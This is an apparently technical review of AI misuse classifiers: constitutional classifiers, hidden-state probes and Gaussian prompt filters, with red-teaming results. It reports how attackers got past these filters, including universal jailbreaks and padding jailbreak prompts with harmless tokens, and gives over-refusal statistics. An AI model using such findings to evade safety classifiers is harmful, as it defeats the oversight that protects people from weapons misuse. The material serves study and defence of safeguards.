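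Human attackers did better than the synthetic test might suggest. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Four got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak. The demonstration gave attackers automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.

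False positives were also much more common on harmless chemistry than in ordinary traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a benchmark of much harder science questions. As with identity terms in toxic-comment detection, the error rate was low on average but high for harmless texts that resembled harmful ones. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on these questions at the same level of robustness.

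Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five models in the same series and found that robustness rose consistently with model size. Adding more kinds of augmentation also generally helped. They measured both effects as recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

They also chose the system's thresholds by measuring which ones gave the highest recall on jailbreaks while keeping false positives on ordinary chats and difficult harmless prompts below set limits. This avoids the calibration problem of guard models, because the scores need to rank texts well but don't need to be accurate probabilities. The method depends on the harmless test texts resembling real traffic.

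### Reusing the chat model's computation

Much of the added computation came from running separate language models as classifiers. Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect harmful prompts using computation the chat model already performs (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons.

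One of their methods is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the chat model's hidden states. The probe is discriminative because they fitted its weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. Another method shares the chat model's earlier layers and retrains only a copy of its last layer or layers.

A chat model with one retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the chat model's size. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the chat model's size, and they needed almost no extra computation. The study's compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture secret.

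A probe's performance on long prompts depends heavily on how it combines evidence from individual tokens. Suppose a probe gives 390 tokens log-odds of −3 and ten consecutive tokens log-odds of 3. The average is −2.85, a probability of harm of 0.05, so the harmful passage barely affects the score. Cunningham and colleagues instead converted each token's log-odds to a probability and kept a running average that gives the newest token a weight of one half. They used the highest value of this average as the score. In the example, it climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 over the ten harmful tokens. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. GeDi's length normalization has the same weakness.

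Performance on synthetic training data poorly predicted performance on new attacks. Classifiers with only a few retrained layers had a much higher loss on the training distribution than fully retrained ones that did equally well on the test set. The test set included unfamiliar rewrites and about 2,500 prompts from human attackers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sharing the layers of a large model helps with unfamiliar text. However, the human attackers had been trying to defeat other classifiers, and the study did not test attacks designed to defeat the probes themselves.

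### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed both robustness and compute use. The earlier system judged replies without their prompts, but some replies are recognisable as harmful only in context. The new "exchange classifier" judges the reply and prompt together, and keeps doing so as the reply grows.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives their results for four systems, including the cascade and the final system, which are described below.

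| System | Vulnerabilities found / attack queries | Per thousand queries | Computation relative to the earlier system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

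The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half that of the earlier system, but the counts are very small. If both systems had been equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would favour the exchange classifier at least this much about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the earlier one gives about 15 percent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards and some of the questions changed between rounds. The case for judging the whole exchange therefore rests partly on the reasoning behind it, not only on these results.

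The evidence on compute use is much stronger. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about a third of that. About 10 percent of traffic reaches the second, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, with the first stage accounting for 77 percent of the total.

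The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the chat model's hidden states, which adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, so the average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was. For the exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the log-odds from the probe and the second classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

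The probe reads all the layers at once and learns from labels that apply to whole exchanges. This causes a difficulty, since a harmful exchange may begin with perfectly harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues average the log-odds over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged log-odds and τ, which they set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are. If a harmful exchange has averaged log-odds of −4, −3 and 2 at three positions, the third gets 99 percent of the weight. The probe is then hardly penalised for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts the heaviest penalty on the most confident false alarm. The underlying loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the label, so this probe is also discriminative.

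On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did nearly as well as the second-stage classifier, which takes much more compute, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0, and that its refusal rate is 87 percent lower than the original system's. That drop is from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, the reduction is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

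Even small differences in refusal rates matter when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get weapons information and the filter catches 95 percent of such attempts. If the filter refuses 0.38 percent of all conversations, it makes about 39 wrong refusals for every correct one. If it refuses 0.05 percent, it makes about four.

No attacker in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Attackers in the programme also found none for the cascade, under a strict standard that required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

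### The missing generative classifier

Neither paper tested a generative classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with an unguarded Claude and with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged texts with no examples, with 32 examples or after reasoning step by step. The 2026 paper compared different versions of Anthropic's own system. The results show that a discriminative filter can be robust and add little compute, but they don't show that a generative one would do worse.

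A fair test would train both kinds of classifier on the same synthetic examples, set them to the same refusal rate, and have the same people attack them. A label-first classifier could score a reply as it is generated, as GeDi does, but it couldn't share the chat model's computation because its class token comes before the text.

A cascade would keep the extra compute manageable. If a generative second stage needed two passes instead of the current one's single pass, average compute would rise from 0.055 to 0.11 units, still about a quarter of the original cascade's. The generative stage's errors might also differ more from the probe's than another discriminative classifier's would, which would make the combination stronger. Another option is to fit a generative model to the hidden states, which the probe already reads with little extra compute.

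### Changes later in 2026

The 0.05 percent refusal rate applies to traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and does not carry over to newer models. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". The system switches to a less capable model when a biology question is flagged. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August an update had cut these switches by about 85 percent in testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for biology and medical questions in September, and reports roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Interventions can drop because of a better classifier, a higher threshold or a narrower policy, so these figures alone don't show that the classifiers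 became more accurate.

Human red-teaming has also become a less demanding test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an attack-finding method at least as effective as all the paid participants combined in its bounty programmes, which tested its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A filter that withstands 1,700 hours of human effort may not withstand such a method.

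Anthropic has since added another discriminative check that reuses the chat model's computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude rates the safety of the conversation in a few tokens. The check needs little extra computation because the intermediate results for the conversation are already in memory. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent on Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful by that standard, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct flag. That is too many for automatic blocking, but Zhang and colleagues use the check as an additional layer that also ranks conversations for human review.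 They have found large-scale misuse with it that their other methods missed.

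## Gaussian class models on a language model's hidden states

A developer can fit a generative classifier to a chat model's hidden states instead of to text, which avoids the extra passes of a generative text classifier and the need to learn about spelling and topic. When a chat model processes a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state for every token. Each hidden state is a vector of several thousand numbers, and the last token's vector reflects the whole prompt. The developer collects these last-token vectors from labelled prompts, then fits one normal distribution to the vectors from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts. No class token comes before the prompt, so one pass is enough for any number of classes, and the chat model makes that pass anyway.

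Gaussian class models apply Gaussian discriminant analysis to a language model's hidden state h instead of the text x. They are generative because they model p(h|y) and apply Bayes' rule, but they do not estimate the probability of the text.

### From distance to probability

As before, μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the harmful and harmless vectors, and both classes share a covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance from a new vector h to class y measures how far h is from the class mean, relative to the usual variation in that direction:

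d_y = √[(h − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_y)]

The density of a normal distribution is proportional to exp(−½d²), so Bayes' rule gives

p(harmful|h) = p(harmful) exp(−½d₁²) / [p(harmful) exp(−½d₁²) + p(harmless) exp(−½d₀²)]

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with a mean of (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (3, 1) for harmful ones. In both classes, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A new prompt with h = (3, 0) is closer to the harmful mean by ordinary distance, 1 away instead of 3. But its Mahalanobis distance is 2 to the harmful mean, because a difference of 1 in the second coordinate is two standard deviations, and 1 to the harmless mean, because a difference of 3 in the first coordinate is one standard deviation. With equal priors, the probability that the prompt is harmful is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e^(−0.5)), or 0.18.

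With a shared Σ, the log-odds are again a weighted sum of the features. In the example they are ⅓h₁ + 4h₂ − 2.5, which equals −1.5 for this prompt.

The covariance matrix also keeps the classifier from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 in harmless prompts and 2 in harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. For a prompt with h = (2, 2), naive Bayes gives log-odds of 4 that the prompt is harmful, or a probability of 0.98. If the features have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, they carry nearly the same information, and using the full covariance matrix lowers the log-odds to 2.1, or a probability of 0.89.

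A logistic regression probe also classifies with a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so it is the classical discriminative counterpart of this method. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that both methods find the same direction if the classes are normal with a shared covariance matrix and the data are unlimited. Efron's result suggests that the Gaussian method needs fewer examples than logistic regression if the normal model is right.

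*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a variant that fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, which makes the boundary between the classes curved. Two matrices are harder to estimate than one, so the method first projects the hidden states onto a smaller set of directions in which they vary most.

### Too many dimensions for the data

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,096 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the method fails. Developers therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix, I, before inverting:

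w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where w is the vector of weights. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w points along the difference between the means.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied λ on two tasks, telling true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. In three chat models, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts. The plain difference between means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89.

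They also point out that, with few examples, logistic regression approaches the largest-margin rule as its regularization penalty shrinks to zero, even if the Gaussian model is correct. The largest-margin rule depends on the examples nearest the boundary, while the Gaussian rule depends on averages over all the examples.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports that leaving out regularisation reduced a similar filter's F1 on harmful prompts from 86.3 to 61.3 for Llama. These figures need confirmation because the paper's text and table disagree about which kind of regularisation works best with 100 examples.

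### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a prompt filter this way, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM). They run the labelled prompts through a chat model once and store the last token's vector at every layer. They then fit a Gaussian classifier with a shared, regularised covariance matrix at each layer, which gives a probability of harm P_l for layer l. The final score is

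σ(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_L P_L)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds to a probability, and L is the number of layers. They train the weights to predict the labels, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. The useful layers differ between models, and in Mistral they are mostly in the middle while in OLMo2 they are near the end.

The paper misprints the formula for a layer's probability. The printed exponent is the distance itself instead of −½ times its square, so the formula gives the more distant class the higher probability. In the two-dimensional example above, the probability of harm would be 0.73 instead of 0.18. The paper elsewhere describes storing Σ⁻¹μ for each class, as the standard linear rule requires, so the implementation probably uses the correct formula.

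MLPM is a hybrid of generative and discriminative methods, because its layer weights, like the scale α in GeDi, are trained discriminatively. This makes the prior harder to change. An operator can put a new base rate into each layer's formula, but the weights will still reflect the old one. It is simpler to correct the final score, as with any discriminative filter.

The filter adds less than 0.001 percent to the computation needed to process a prompt, and it stores about 24 kilobytes per layer if it keeps only the linear rule. An operator who also wanted to use the distances to flag unfamiliar prompts would need the full inverse covariance matrix, which takes about 34 megabytes per layer at the same precision.

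### How well it works

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a set of plain and adversarial prompts from WildGuard's developers, and tested it on eight datasets. Its average F1 was 90.18 with OLMo2, an open model with seven billion parameters. WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison, scored 88.93, and the next-best probe on OLMo2 scored 87.35. With the other three chat models, MLPM beat the other probes but not WildGuard.

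The table gives the average F1 for four versions of the filter. Using Euclidean distance is equivalent to using a probe along the difference between the class means.

| Chat model | Euclidean, last layer | Mahalanobis, last layer | Euclidean, several layers | Mahalanobis, several layers (MLPM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.17 | 86.25 | 83.73 | 88.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.39 | 84.18 | 80.38 | 87.55 |
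| OLMo2 7B | 83.61 | 89.44 | 85.74 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.97 | 85.36 | 78.96 | 85.95 |

Accounting for the covariance adds 6 to 10 points when the filter uses only the last layer. Using more layers adds another 0.6 to 3.4 points. On OLMo2, a single Gaussian classifier on the last layer already scores higher than WildGuard.

However, the average F1 is a poor measure of how the filter would perform in use. Two of the eight datasets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. It would also score 95.0 on WildJailbreak, where 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful. MLPM scored below 95.0 on WildJailbreak with every chat model except OLMo2. About two thirds of MLPM's lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat alone, where MLPM scored 76.51 and WildGuard 70.14.

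The OLMo2 version wrongly flagged an average of 0.8 percent of prompts across seven sets of ordinary prompts, such as exam questions and programming tasks, compared with 1.3 percent for WildGuard. The rate on real traffic is probably higher. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, 12.7 percent of them harmful. If MLPM's precision and recall were equal there, its F1 would imply a false-positive rate of about 3.4 percent. At that rate, traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000 would produce about 45 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught.

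The filter also missed some kinds of harm far more often than others. On WildGuardMix, the versions for all four chat models misclassified 24 percent of the prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination, but none of those about cyberattacks or violence.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also measured what happens when the chat model refuses every prompt that MLPM flags. On Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78 to 16 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9 to 6.2 percent. OLMo2 gave fewer harmful answers to begin with, and their share fell from 21 to 15 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts barely changed.

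### Logistic regression on the same hidden states

MLPM combines several layers while the rival probes use one, so its lead over them does not show that generative training is better. An appendix to the paper makes a more even comparison, between Gaussian discriminant analysis and several discriminative classifiers. The Gaussian scores there are identical to the last-layer scores in the table above, so the whole comparison appears to use last-layer states.

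The table below shows the results for logistic regression and for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The last two columns give the F1 on WildGuardMix alone. The paper does not list a WildGuardMix score under the name logistic regression, but one of the rival probes in the appendix has the same averages as logistic regression to two decimals, so the two are almost certainly the same classifier.

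| Chat model | Gaussian, average | Logistic regression, average | XGBoost, average | Gaussian, WildGuardMix | Logistic regression, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 86.25 | 84.51 | 86.02 | 85.39 | 86.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.18 | 84.32 | 82.15 | 85.31 | 85.73 |
| OLMo2 7B | 89.44 | 86.82 | 89.37 | 87.93 | 87.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.36 | 84.36 | 84.47 | 84.85 | 85.18 |

On average, the Gaussian classifier beats logistic regression with three of the four chat models. On WildGuardMix, where the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, logistic regression does better with three of the four. So where the Gaussian classifier has an advantage, it comes from datasets from other sources.

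The largest gains with Llama and OLMo2 are on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, two of the datasets where harmful prompts are in the minority. A classifier that flags fewer prompts would gain F1 on such datasets, so part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage may come from an effectively higher threshold. A higher threshold can't explain all of it, because the Gaussian classifier also caught more of the harmful prompts in HarmBench with all four chat models. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show how much of the advantage comes from the threshold, but the paper does not report it.

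In the same appendix, the best rival probe on OLMo2 scores 89.37, the same as XGBoost, but it scores 87.35 in the main comparison. If the higher figure is right, MLPM's lead over the rival probes on OLMo2 shrinks from 2.83 points to 0.81.

### Few examples and unfamiliar prompts

With 1,000 training examples, MLPM had an F1 of 86.18 on Llama, against 84.08 for the better rival probe. The scores were 85.05 and 82.02 on Mistral, 87.07 and 87.19 on OLMo2, and 83.96 and 82.59 on Qwen3, so the rival was slightly ahead only on OLMo2. The table's caption describes these scores as averages over all eight datasets, but the main text says they are for WildGuardMix, and the rivals' scores with full training data match the main text. WildGuard, which needs a separate language model, scored 88.04 on WildGuardMix.

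Averaged over the four chat models, MLPM led the better rival by 0.7 points with 100 examples, 1.6 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000. If generative training were the reason for the lead, it would be expected to be largest, not smallest, when examples are scarce. One reason for this pattern may be that MLPM estimates a full covariance matrix, as in Efron's comparison. MLPM also learns its layer weights from the same prompts as its means and covariances. With 100 examples, every layer's classifier may fit those prompts almost perfectly, which leaves little basis for choosing between layers.

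Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured generalisation by training on one of three datasets and testing on five others. The table, calculated from their results, shows MLPM's lead over the better rival probe in points of average F1 across those five datasets.

| Training data | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | +2.2 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| ToxicChat | +8.2 | +7.3 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
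| WildGuardMix | +1.9 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.8 |

MLPM generalised better in 10 of the 12 cases, and by a wide margin when trained on ToxicChat. But the choice of training data mattered at least as much as the choice of classifier. On OLMo2, MLPM averaged 93.4 on the five datasets after training on WildGuardMix and 83.4 after training on Aegis. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues more generally that probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise.

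MLPM's accuracy also depends on how the chat model that supplies the hidden states was trained. With the version of OLMo2 that had only basic pretraining, its average F1 was 79.99. After the first stage of instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers, it was 89.59, close to the final model's 90.18. Much of the filter's accuracy therefore comes from instruction tuning. Kumar and colleagues preferred base models for scoring text, but instruction-tuned models work better for supplying hidden states.

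None of these tests involved attackers who could try their prompts against MLPM. Each layer's boundary is linear, like that of a logistic regression probe, so fitting it generatively gives no obvious protection against someone who can search for prompts that cross it. Relying on the last token may also be a weakness. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that appending 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered their filter's F1 from 86.3 to 81.5. Averaging over all tokens is not an easy fix, because it lowered MLPM's F1 by 1.7 to 3.3 points even without an attack.

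### Mean-difference probes

The simplest of these models ignores the covariance and scores a hidden state along μ₁ − μ₀. Marks and Tegmark tested it on true and false statements, such as sentences that place a city in a country. On Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, it classified statements from other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression, but it was less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model. They applied the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

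In the MLPM ablation, by contrast, the covariance made a large difference even though seven of the eight test sets came from other sources. This may be because Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets to vary little except in whether the statements are true. Chat prompts also vary in length, language, format and topic, and the covariance matrix gives less weight to directions where these differences are large.

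### When the normal model does not fit

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares similar classifiers on the same hidden states. The classifiers' task is to tell factual text from hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. The paper uses three models and three datasets of about 4,100 to 20,000 examples. The table gives the average AUROC.

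| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between means | 0.834 |
| Gaussian, shared regularised covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |

The discriminative classifier did better here. This agrees with Liang and Jordan's analysis of misspecified models, since a standard statistical test rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Regularisation affected the result more than the choice between generative and discriminative training did. Adding a penalty raised logistic regression's AUROC by 0.024, three times the gap between the unpenalised version and the Gaussian classifier. The MLPM comparison gives no regularisation setting for its logistic regression, and a different penalty might have reversed some of its results.

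### A neural probe

A discriminative probe can be nonlinear. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters on the last token's final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 was 83.5 on Aegis 2.0 (WildGuard scored 81.9) and 82.7 on BeaverTails (WildGuard scored 84.4). The probe ran in less than a millisecond.

Its F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak is less impressive than it looks, because Khatri and colleagues used only the plain prompts and left out the jailbreaks. They also trained and tested on the same source each time, whereas MLPM was tested mostly on datasets it was not trained on, so the scores are not comparable.

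Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in hidden states is linearly separable, but they did not test a linear probe. In the MLPM appendix, the Gaussian classifier beat a small discriminative neural network with all four chat models, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. This suggests that a neural network's extra flexibility does little for accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Anthropic's probes are linear, and they cope with human attackers as part of a larger system.

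### Using Gaussians to check a discriminative guard

Researchers can also use a model of harmful hidden states to test another filter. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three discriminative guards, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each guard computes a weighted sum of its last hidden state, z = wᵀh + b, and converts it to a probability with a logistic function. The researchers then ran 10,000 toxic texts through each guard and fitted a mixture of up to three normal distributions to the hidden states.

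If the hidden states in one part of the mixture are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, the guard's log-odds z are also normally distributed, with mean wᵀμ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The normal cumulative distribution function then gives the share of that part above the threshold. For example, if z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a guard with a probability threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero, flags about 91 percent of that part.

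At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the method estimated that the GPT-2 guard would flag 90 percent of toxic texts, the Llama guard 80 percent and the BERT guard 55 percent. Kezins and colleagues call these figures probabilistic certificates. The certificates are guarantees about the fitted mixture, so they hold for real texts only if the mixture fits those texts.

The guards' measured recall suggests that it often doesn't. On 100 toxic texts from the same collection, the guards caught 85, 100 and 86 percent respectively. The thresholds were chosen on those same texts, which makes the measured figures somewhat optimistic but is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap for BERT. For Llama, 10,000 texts were too few to fit a full covariance matrix, so the fit ignored correlations between dimensions, which can make the variance of z badly wrong.

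They also drew boxes around the harmful hidden states and checked whether a guard would flag every point inside, but every box contained points that the guard would pass. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes had scores of 0.07 or less, so the guards were already missing real examples. The BERT guard still missed texts like these when its threshold was lowered to 0.13, even though its estimated coverage under the Gaussian mixture was 100 percent. A normal distribution fitted to typical harmful texts can badly underestimate how many unusual ones a guard will miss, and attackers look for those texts.
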